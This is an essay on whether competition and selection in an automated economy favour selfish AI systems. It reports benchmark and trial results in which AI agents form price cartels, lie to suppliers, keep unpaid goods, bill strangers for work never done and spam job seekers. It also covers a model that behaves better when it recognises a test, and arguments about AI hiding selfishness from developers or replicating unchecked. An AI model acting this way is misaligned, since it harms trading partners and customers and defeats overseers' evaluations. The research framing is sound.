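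Some AI agents used email to fix prices. In early 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In a test with three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

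In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports results from September, none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price.

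The table shows the average balance after a year of running a machine alone, and the conduct that Andon Labs observed in either version of the test.

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not given | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
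| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

Astra, the most profitable model, was also the most honest, so success in this market doesn't require deceit. But if owners chose models by profit, selection would barely favor Astra over GPT-6 Sol, which cheats its suppliers. After running costs, Astra leads by only about $380, and the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Astra's score a margin of $1,074 either way.

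Comparing different models is a poor way to measure what dishonesty earns, because the models also differ in skill. Comparing successive versions from one company is somewhat better, and among Anthropic's models better conduct has twice coincided with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier versions and made less money. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and also earned less than Opus 5, but the earnings figures for those two models come from solo runs, where they had nobody to collude with. A cleaner test would run the same model through the same year of business with and without permission to lie.

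Conduct has varied from one model to the next. By May 2026, Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics of its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that these tactics had returned in Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game, and Opus 5.5 in none. These changes came from how the developers trained each model, since no model inherits anything from the winners of earlier games.

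The models in each game vary and earn different amounts, which is enough for sorting, but heredity is missing because every run starts afresh. A policy that Grok 4.7 wrote into its own notes, to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, suggests what a business could pass on. The policy is a routine in the evolutionary economists' sense, and an owner who opened a second machine by copying the agent and its notes would copy the policy too.

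Newer models may also notice that they are being tested. The Chinese article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the same model cheated on a different task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Good conduct in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real suppliers.

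### Shops with real customers

AI shopkeepers have so far done badly with real customers. An AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's offices lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts. Another, at the Wall Street Journal, started with $1,000 and went broke after it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

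In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The rent of $7,500 a month would alone use up that sum in just over 13 months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A café in Stockholm run by another Andon Labs agent, Mona, started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers.

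Human buyers still filter out a lot in these shops, but this has little effect on which agents survive, because Andon Labs covers the losses in order to learn from them. Its founders have said they have no plans for a chain of AI-run stores, so a successful shop wouldn't be copied either.

Andon Labs began a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each thought up and launched five online businesses, which sold things like funeral programmes and translations. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a web address but no human help, and the agents had to offer easy refunds and couldn't approach strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

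| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. A business that did nothing would have beaten all 15. Most new businesses lose money at first, so an owner who judged them on profit after three days and copied the winner would select for agents that avoid spending, regardless of what they might have earned in a year. This illustrates Branwen's warning about fast internal measures. The trial included no copying, and 77 hours is too short to tell which businesses, if any, could have survived.

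### When software does the shopping

Sellers face different selection pressures if people let AI agents choose products for them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an agent sees eight products on one page and buys one. By default, they told the agent to choose something suitable for a typical person. Over several thousand trials with three models, they randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels.

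The agents preferred cheaper products with better ratings, but they also responded to factors unrelated to quality. All three favoured products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be selected. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label reduced it to 8% or 9%. A seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge 65% to 138% more without losing sales, which would give considerable power to whoever awards the label.

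Some of this resembles human shopping, since people also favour products near the top of a page, though Allouah and colleagues didn't test people in the same shop. The more important difference may be that AI buyers are more alike than human ones. An unusual stapler can stay on the market if a few of its millions of potential human customers like it. In the experiment, the agents never bought some of the stapler brands. If most households used the same model, such products could disappear even though people would have bought them, and sellers would become less varied.

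Product preferences also differ between models and between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved between products although the products had not changed. Frequent updates could therefore keep sellers' adaptations from accumulating.

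Sellers can adapt quickly, however. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced large gains, up to 23.6 points. Rivals can easily copy a good description exactly, so heredity could be strong in such a market. Only one seller rewrote its description in the experiment, and only once. The gain would presumably shrink if all eight sellers did the same.

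Shoppers can correct some of this by telling their agents what they want. Telling agents to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it and less influenced by the shop's label, but telling them to ignore position hardly helped. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may choose better, since each generation in the study made fewer simple mistakes than the last. But people could keep all their purchasing power and still lose some of their influence, because sellers would adapt to the agents' tendencies as well as to their owners' wishes.

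### If AI sellers buy little from people

These agents spend their owners' money. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, ask what happens when people and AI agents each have money of their own. Theirs is a mathematical model with no experiment behind it. In the two-party version, let A be the people and B the AI firms. In each period A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and the rest on its own, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A's. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends at home and b from each dollar it spends on B's products, its long-run benefit per period is

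**q × (pb + (1 − p)a) / (p + q)**

Suppose B spends everything on A's products, so q is 1. If A buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money and gets a. If A buys everything from B, A holds only half of the money and gets b/2, so B's products have to be at least twice as good to be worth buying. In general they have to be (1 + q)/q times as good, because the less B buys, the longer money that goes to B takes to come back. If B spends only a tenth of its money on what people make, its products must be 11 times as good.

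Cai and colleagues conclude that in some equilibria very capable agents do nothing for less capable ones, which trade among themselves. If people were the less capable agents, they would keep their purchasing power, but only over what other people produce.

The model leaves out much that could change this result. A dollar's worth of each product always provides the same benefit, so AI firms can't win customers by cutting prices. People also receive no dividends or public benefits, which would return money to them without any sales. And in the model people can always fall back on their own products, but they would need land and energy to make them, like the people in Restrepo's zone without AI.

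### Working to stay switched on

In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), agents worked for the energy they needed to keep running, not for customers. Zhang and Shang created 24 separate worlds with six agents each, using models from OpenAI's GPT family and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay running and 0.08 units each time it called the language model, and it was permanently out once it reached zero. Each day offered three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only a correct solution created new energy. The agents could also talk, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them to trade or cooperate.

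In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. This was about a quarter of the roughly 3,800 units they used on daily charges and model calls, so they lasted an average of 11 days out of a possible 25. The puzzles could have supplied 70 units a day, and six agents used about 29, so a more capable group could have supported itself.

The agents made 86 transfers of energy. In 32 cases, the transfer gave an agent enough energy to cover the next day's charge when it would otherwise have fallen short, and in 30 of these the agent was still running after the charge. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid within a day. There were no transfers in two worlds, or in a trial world where there was no work to do.

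Zhang and Shang also varied who handed out the puzzles. In half of these worlds the agents elected a leader who assigned the work, and in the other half they held the same elections but the work was assigned at random. Elected leaders gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. But work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest periods an agent went without work were shorter. One candidate promised a supporter one of the three puzzles, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

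When energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to one, but the agents still competed for office and traded votes for work. Removing the instruction to survive changed little as long as agents could still run out of energy. The rules of these worlds affected the agents' behavior more than the wording of their goals did.

Agents in this experiment could die but couldn't copy themselves, so it shows at most sorting rather than Darwinian selection. Survival depended on getting access to puzzles, solving them and receiving help, and no later agent inherited a survivor's habits. Human buyers were also only partly absent, because people chose the puzzles and decided what a solution was worth, just as they set the reward in *Economy of Minds*. If the survivors had left copies, elected leaders who kept the work for themselves would probably have multiplied, and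 agents whose partners rescued them might have too. Only further generations would show which habit spread faster.

### Paying their own way and starting copies

Outside simulations, AI agents' documented attempts to make money have gone badly. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. Running them had cost about $2,800, or $400 each. Bottleneck Labs must have covered at least part of this, since an agent paying its own bills would have used up its $300 after about 54 hours.

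Some of the agents turned to fraud and spam. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and spammed them. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. But a single payment of a few hundred dollars would have made Qwen the most successful of the seven agents, and if agents could run for as long as they had money, it would have outlasted the others. Most of the agents spent much of their time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Such a rule would also favour sleeping, because it saves money even though it earns nothing.

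The agents in this trial could not reproduce. Those in *Make Me a Million-Bench* came closer because they could start sub-agents, but a sub-agent is like an employee, working on its parent's business with its parent's money. Selection could act on such copies only if they had their own budgets and those that earned more started more copies.

Founders describe much greater success. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) quotes an investor who says they have seen companies make tens of millions in their first year without venture capital, and have met an entrepreneur with a drug in animal testing and no employees. These accounts come from people with a stake in the companies. Even a firm without employees still has a founder who chooses its goals and can close it.

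One of the companies in the article comes closer to reproduction. Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch built two automated biology laboratories, recorded what they had learned, and gave the record to an AI agent that is now managing construction of a third. The agent has a budget of about $500,000, orders the instruments and instructs the contractors. The third laboratory will inherit methods from the first two, so there is some heredity. But the first two had not made any discoveries when Reiter and Busch decided to build the third, and its budget didn't depend on which of the earlier laboratories worked better.

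## Would planning and design override selection?

Reiter and Busch's third laboratory came from a plan, not from selection. People plan much of what companies do, and AI systems may one day plan further ahead than people can. If planners decide which firms and AI systems to copy, they may be able to stop selection from favouring traits that nobody wants.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expects planners to fail to override selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition between companies and between countries will shape AI systems more than their designers' good intentions will, and that it will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending harm or even knowing what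 a person is.

The argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because users adapt them to different tasks and set different limits on them. They will resemble earlier systems even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Some will also spread faster than others.

Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It may seldom do so, but it will earn slightly more on average, so other companies will adopt it. Similarly, an AI system that runs half the office will probably outlast one that its owner can switch off without disruption. A system that only seems useful can also spread if its owner can't tell the difference.

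These examples make a direction of selection plausible but don't measure its strength. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, but they understand much less about the systems that replaced such programs, because developers gave up transparency for performance. Another of the paper's examples fits the argument less well. Microsoft made its browser Internet Explorer hard to remove, which helped it for some years, but when it became slow and insecure, users abandoned it for Google's Chrome.

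### Dogs, cats and airlines

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they dispute that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most breeds became friendly and obedient because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from having puppies. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, with no breeder choosing the parents.

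Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this standard, since people decide which ones to release and which to withdraw. Harris notes that AI systems already do a substantial part of the design work on their successors, but expects people to decide, at least at first, which systems get computing power. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

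Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that managers can't choose freely because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between natural and artificial selection loses its importance. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

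Developers understand little of what goes on inside their AI systems, but breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about genes. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but they can manage without understanding a trait's causes as long as its effects show up in time to respond.

An AI system might hide its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would already have to be selfish. They argue that for selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and reacting, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Ely and Szentes's model provides one, at least under its assumptions about measurement errors, because altered machines in the model can spread unnoticed without trying to deceive anyone.

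Boudry and Friederich both accept that AI systems would become dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. In a shorter version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry reports that writing the paper brought their views closer together. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI, and Boudry takes the possibility more seriously. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates Boudry's view that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or artificial.

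Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars criticised the optimistic parts of the argument in a journal paper on "Evolvable AI", and that the journal has since published his commentary with their reply. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he sees much common ground with them, because they also distinguish cases where people act as breeders from cases where AI systems reproduce on their own.

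### Who does the breeding when people stop buying?

*The Selfish Machine* treats consumers as the main breeders in a market. If people lost their purchasing power, they would lose this role, but owners and managers would still decide which AI systems to copy inside their firms. So would governments when they bought or licensed systems, and automated firms when they bought from one another.

These new breeders could have plenty of foresight. A steelworks choosing between two mining robots would reject one that damaged its furnaces, but it would have no commercial reason to reject one that drained a nearby village's wells. An airline that carried only machine parts would still try to protect its planes and cargo, but it would have less reason to care about the people living under its flight paths.

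The breeder's criteria therefore matter more than its foresight. Boudry and Friederich's optimism depends on selectors rewarding traits that are unrelated or opposed to those blind selection would reward. But an investment fund might copy the AI manager of whichever firm grew fastest last year. The fund would be choosing deliberately, yet still rewarding growth, as blind selection does. The manager would be domesticated in the technical sense, even though nobody had bred it to be gentle.

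People can direct selection without purchasing power. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, and the shorter version of Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* attributes this mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to very strict rules. People didn't have to be customers to influence how reactors were designed. They could keep this influence after losing their wages, as long as governments still answered to them.

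A population of firms could also go feral without any AI system escaping. If owners set up software to open new branches and reinvest the profits, then stop checking on it, nobody is choosing which branches to copy any more. The owners could still step in, as a farmer could round up cattle that have run wild.

### Cowen's request for a model

About a month after Hendrycks's paper appeared, Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that the paper contained only verbal arguments. He asked for a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists routinely build. He wanted it to include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that they can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work.

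If an agent doesn't mind risk, its employer can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep all the profit. The agent then has a strong reason to work well, because it bears the full loss if it slacks off. An agent that dislikes risk needs a steadier income, so it will slack off to some extent. Cowen adds that if AI systems slacked off completely, people would stop investing in them, which is itself a kind of selection.

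The fixed-fee contract gives the best incentive, but it also lets AI systems retain earnings, which is a drawback if they can copy themselves. Suppose a business makes 100 a year under an AI manager and the owner charges a fee of 90. The manager keeps 10, plus everything it earns above 100 if it improves, and it can spend this money on more copies of itself.

Several models have appeared since Cowen's request, but they don't settle the question. In Ely and Szentes's model, selection leaves people with nothing unless buyers can see what they are buying. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, human help can sustain helpful AI. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them change how they design successors in response to what people or rivals do. A more far-reaching objection to Hendrycks is based on this kind of strategic planning.

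### What if every planner puts growth first?

Suppose some automated firms aim to support people eventually, some to prove theorems, and some only to grow. Each can earn 20% a year on whatever it reinvests, so a dollar becomes about 95 dollars in 25 years. A firm whose aim can wait will achieve far more by reinvesting now and spending later. If all the firms see this, they will all reinvest everything and grow at the same rate.

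Selection would then have no effect on their aims. Following Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks says in an appendix that selection acts on a trait only if the trait covaries with how much information its carriers leave behind and is part of the reason for it. In the Price equation, let z be 1 for firms that will eventually serve people and 0 for all others, and suppose the firms with z = 1 own 30% of all capital. If every firm grows by a factor of 1.2, the covariance between z and growth is zero. With exact copying, the inheritance term is also zero, so the average of z stays at 0.30 indefinitely.

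If the firms that want to serve people start at once and spend 1% of their capital on doing so each year, they grow by a factor of 1.19 a year while the others grow by 1.20. The selection term is about −0.0018 in the first year, and after a century these firms own about 16% of all capital.

| Policy of the firms that want to serve people | Their share at the start | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
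| Reinvest everything, serve people later | 30% | 30% |
| Spend 1% of capital on people each year | 30% | 16% |
| Spend 5% of capital on people each year | 30% | 0.6% |

A firm also has to keep a record of what its growth is for, but a few pages of instructions would be a tiny fraction of the data that an automated firm needs anyway. If storing them slowed each generation's growth by one part in a billion, a rival without them would need nearly 700 million generations to double its size relative to the firm.

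People have made the same argument about settling space with self-replicating probes. Probes that carry instructions to create good lives at the end of the journey might travel a trillionth more slowly than probes designed only to spread. After ten billion light years they would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the effect of a few chance delays. The expansion of the universe also limits how far any probe can get, so this tiny disadvantage can't keep growing forever. The probes would have to put off creating those lives until the journey ends, but that kind of patience may be easier to build into a machine than to find in a person.

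Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies similar reasoning to competition between people and AI systems with other aims. The assumption is that people with similar resources and AI systems working for them could use an equivalent of any strategy such a system could use to gain lasting influence. The name comes from a proof about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. If the assumption holds, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should end up with about 90% of the influence.

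By this reasoning, owners can keep whatever share they already have. People who own nothing when the contest begins have nothing to reinvest, so they gain nothing. Households that depend on a 30% share would also need something else to live on while they wait.

If firms with good and bad aims behave identically as long as growth benefits them, buyers and regulators can't tell them apart by watching what they do. Neither natural selection nor deliberate selection based on behavior would then act on aims that have no effect on growth. People could choose the right firms only by inspecting their software or knowing who built them and how.

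### Where the strategies stop being equal

Some aims require spending that can't be postponed. A firm that exists to feed people has to start before they starve, and an owner who hopes to decide later how to use a fortune has to stay alive until then. This spending slows growth, so over time selection favours whoever can put it off, as in the models of selection for patience. An AI system that works for people with urgent needs therefore can't fully copy the strategy of one that has no such needs to meet.

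Other aims rule out some ways of growing. A firm that wants people to be healthy in a thousand years can reinvest everything, but one that refuses to poison anybody now has to give up any profit from doing so. Hendrycks gives the example of an agent told only to avoid getting caught. A more scrupulous agent could have the same final aim but could not use every available strategy. Selection would remove such scruples even if it left long-term hopes untouched.

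Attitudes to risk also matter, even between equals. Suppose a reckless group of firms and a cautious group of the same size are competing to control the energy supply. Either group can make an all-out attempt to seize it, which succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise wrecks the supply for everyone. If neither tries, each has an even chance of ending up in control. Both groups value their own victory at 10 and a wrecked supply at 0. The reckless group also values the other's victory at 0, but the cautious group values it at 7 because people would at least still have energy.

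The cautious group decides first. If it waits, the reckless group will make the attempt, because a 60% chance of victory is better than 50%. The reckless group's attempt is worth 0.6 × 7, or 4.2, to the cautious group. Making the attempt first is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and giving up is worth 7, so the cautious group gives up. It loses because it cares what happens to everybody else, even though both groups had the same resources and could make the same moves. The strategy-stealing proof doesn't cover this case, because it applies to games in which one side's loss is exactly the other's gain.

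Aims that are easy to measure also have an advantage, because developers can train AI systems for them more reliably and allies can agree on them more easily. An owner who wants profit can check an account balance, but one who wants customers to lead better lives has a harder time telling whether they do.

An exact copy may also lose its parent's aim later, through learning, upgrades or contact with others. Suppose that in each generation one in 1,000 firms that serve people turns into a firm that seeks only growth, and one in 10,000 changes in the opposite direction. Even if the two kinds grow equally fast, the share that serves people will move towards 1/11, or about 9%, whatever it was at the start. If all firms serve people at first, about 55% still will after 630 generations. In the Price equation, all of this change is in the inheritance term, because selection does not act on aims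 that have no effect on growth and so does not correct the change.

Finally, a firm may not be free to act on its long-term plan. Suppose one project returns 15% every year, while another returns nothing for four years and then pays back 2.5 times the investment in the fifth. The slow project is better, since five years at 15% only doubles the money. But a fund that moves its capital each year to the firms with the best results would abandon the slow project long before it paid off. To survive, firms with long-term aims would have to imitate those that seek quick returns.

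The equal-strategy argument is therefore strongest for a few large, secure owners with distant aims, and weakest for small firms that need outside money and serve people alive today. Most businesses that sell to households, including the café described at the beginning, are in the second group.

### When there is little variation left

Selection also stops when there are no competitors. One firm or state might come to own nearly all AI systems, and no rival could then outgrow it. Whoever controls it could run it for people's benefit, for their own, or for nobody's, without gaining or losing ground to a competitor. People without purchasing power would depend entirely on the controllers' aims. Selection could still continue among departments competing for budgets within that firm or state.

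Many separate firms could also lose their variety by running the same AI model. They would then tend to make the same decisions, and their growth would depend more on luck, location and existing wealth. But they would still differ in their records, customers and written instructions, and differences in instructions were enough for the agents in *Economy of Minds* to evolve.

A shared model also carries the risk that one flaw will affect every copy at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* uses an earlier model of evolution under shared risks, by Brennan and Lo, in which the inherited trait is the probability of choosing one action over another. Suppose a risky action doubles a lineage in nine periods out of ten and wipes out every copy that took it in the tenth, while a safe action keeps numbers constant. If all copies take the risk, the lineage grows 512-fold over the nine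 good periods and goes extinct in the bad one. If each copy takes the risk with a probability of 80%, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in each good period and shrinks to a fifth of its size in the bad one, so it is about 40 times larger after ten periods. In the long run, selection between lineages would favour models whose copies don't all behave alike, which would bring back some variation.

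Exact copying prevents new variation. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that copy themselves, treats the ability to evolve as a defect for engineers to remove. A machine can compute a checksum, a short number derived from its whole program, and build nothing if the result is wrong. Its designers can also write the program so that almost any accidental change breaks it. Animals and plants tolerate small changes much better because their ancestors evolved through such changes. If every copy is perfect, some machines may still multiply faster than others, but no new kinds appear for selection to act on.

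This would prevent the collapse in Ely and Szentes's model if all machines were sound at the start, since altered machines appear there only through copying errors. But a checksum on the program doesn't cover everything a machine passes on. Freitas and Merkle cite a warning about a robot arm whose construction fault causes it to build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint is correct. Similarly, an automated firm could install perfect software in a new branch along with a misleading customer database. A checksum also doesn't protect against changes that owners make on purpose, which account for most changes in AI models today.

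Perfect copying can even make matters worse if the harmful type already exists, because it helps that type by preserving its preferences exactly. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that preventing new mutants is futile if the original population includes some individuals who want to multiply as much as possible, because they will eventually dominate.

### Could one power stop the process?

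In his essay, the philosopher Bostrom describes where such a contest might lead. He imagines people copying their minds onto computers, like the "ems" that Hanson wrote about. These uploads start to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals displace those who insist on doing their own thinking. The result might be an extremely rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only dull work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone to compete.

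Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so in the past. He also distinguishes two ways of losing, which correspond roughly to absolute and relative disempowerment. People who enjoy life might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

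Bostrom argues that incentives would have to change, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. A country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals and gradually lose ground to them, so selection would resume between countries. If it foresaw this, it might give up the policy in advance. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. It would also have to prevent rivals from evolving within its own borders.

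A country that required its companies to reserve a tenth of their output for people might shrink relative to its neighbours in the same way. It would lose influence over the rest of the world, but it could go on serving its own people if its larger neighbours couldn't seize what it has.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Without competitors, the regime would not face the pressure that now makes badly run states and firms change or fail. Citizens without purchasing power would have no other government to move to.

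In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes humanity in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government might prevent this. Countries might also coordinate well enough to forgo advantages that none of them wants the others to use, or defence might become so much easier than attack that each country could ignore its rivals. Without any of these, Assadi finds it difficult to see what would prevent an evolutionary future. Farming may have spread through this kind of competition. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they won the fights over land because there were more of them.

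AI could make a chosen future easier to achieve, because it could preserve its makers' goals with error correction and return to an earlier version if those goals drifted. Assadi argues that present experience is a poor guide to the future, because technology now changes too quickly for the most competitive institutions of any period to take over. If progress eventually slowed, selection would have time to make such institutions dominant.

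Assadi suggests estimating the chance of each safeguard, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplying the chances of failure. Someone who gives a world government, strong coordination and easy defence a 50% chance each would put the chance of having none of them at 12.5%. To get that below 1%, they would have to give each a chance of about 79%.

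## Which rules could keep an automated economy tied to human needs?

The proposed safeguards act on different conditions for selection. Taxes and public dividends change which firms grow, limits on copying weaken heredity, and audits help buyers and regulators tell systems apart. Property law determines who can own automated firms and what they earn. Without a world government, countries would have to adopt most of these safeguards one at a time, while some of their rivals had not adopted them.

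### How much would have to flow to people?

Suppose people spend $20 trillion out of a total output of $30 trillion, roughly the US proportion. If output grew by 30% in a year, they would need to spend $26 trillion to keep their two-thirds share. If that growth continued, a basic income that only kept up with prices would leave them with less than 5% of spending after ten years. That income could prevent absolute disempowerment if it covered the rising cost of food and land, but only payments that grow with output would prevent relative disempowerment.

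Such payments also slow growth. Take a hypothetical economy without wages, in which capital earns a return of r a year after wear and tear, and firms reinvest everything that people don't receive. If the economy grows at g, then

**people's share of output = 1 − g/r**

An economy with a return of 30% can grow by 20% a year while giving people a third of its output. The table shows other combinations, with output in the first year set at 100.

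| Share of output going to people | Yearly growth | People's spending in the first year | People's spending 25 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 9.6% | 68 | 670 |
| 25% | 22.5% | 25 | 3,990 |
| 10% | 27.0% | 10 | 3,940 |
| 5% | 28.5% | 5 | 2,640 |

After about nine years, people with a 25% share of demand would be spending more than people with a 68% share. But they would have less influence over what firms make, because other buyers would account for three quarters of demand.

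A country that chose 25% while an equally large neighbour chose 5% would have an economy less than a third the size of its neighbour's after 25 years. Its people would still spend about 50% more than the neighbour's. But the neighbour could use its size to outbid or threaten them, or firms could move there to avoid the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to pay people and to subsidise human work in important sectors. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also support redistribution, including a wealth tax. They worry that a basic income would leave people without a purpose, and prefer a job guarantee that pays for work such as mental health support and environmental restoration. A basic income and a job guarantee both give people money to spend, but a job guarantee also requires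 the government to decide which work is worth paying for.

### Funds, taxes and compulsory dividends

A government could instead buy shares in automated firms through a public fund and pay the dividends to everyone. But a fund that pays anything out grows more slowly than the wealth of owners who reinvest everything, so its share of total wealth shrinks. If it held half of all wealth and paid out 2% of its holdings a year, it would need a yearly levy of 1% on other owners' wealth to keep its share. With a return of 30%, those payments would be only about 3% of output. To give people a quarter of output, the fund would have to pay out 15% of its holdings and receive a levy of 7.5%.

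A tax on retained earnings would act more directly on reinvestment, the trait that Pueyo expects selection to favour. In the earlier example, the firm that paid out half of its profit grew by 10% a year, and the one that paid out nothing grew by 20%. A 50% tax on retained earnings would cut these rates to 5% and 10%. The firm that paid out nothing would still grow faster, so the tax would weaken selection for reinvestment without reversing it.

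If every firm had to pay out at least half of its profit, both firms would grow by 10% and selection would no longer favour the one that had paid nothing. But firms can own other firms, and if profits pass through five firms that each pay out half of what they receive, only about 3% reaches a household. A compulsory dividend rule would therefore have to count only payments that leave the business sector. It would also hurt new firms, which often need all their profits to grow.

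### Would owners pay to keep their customers?

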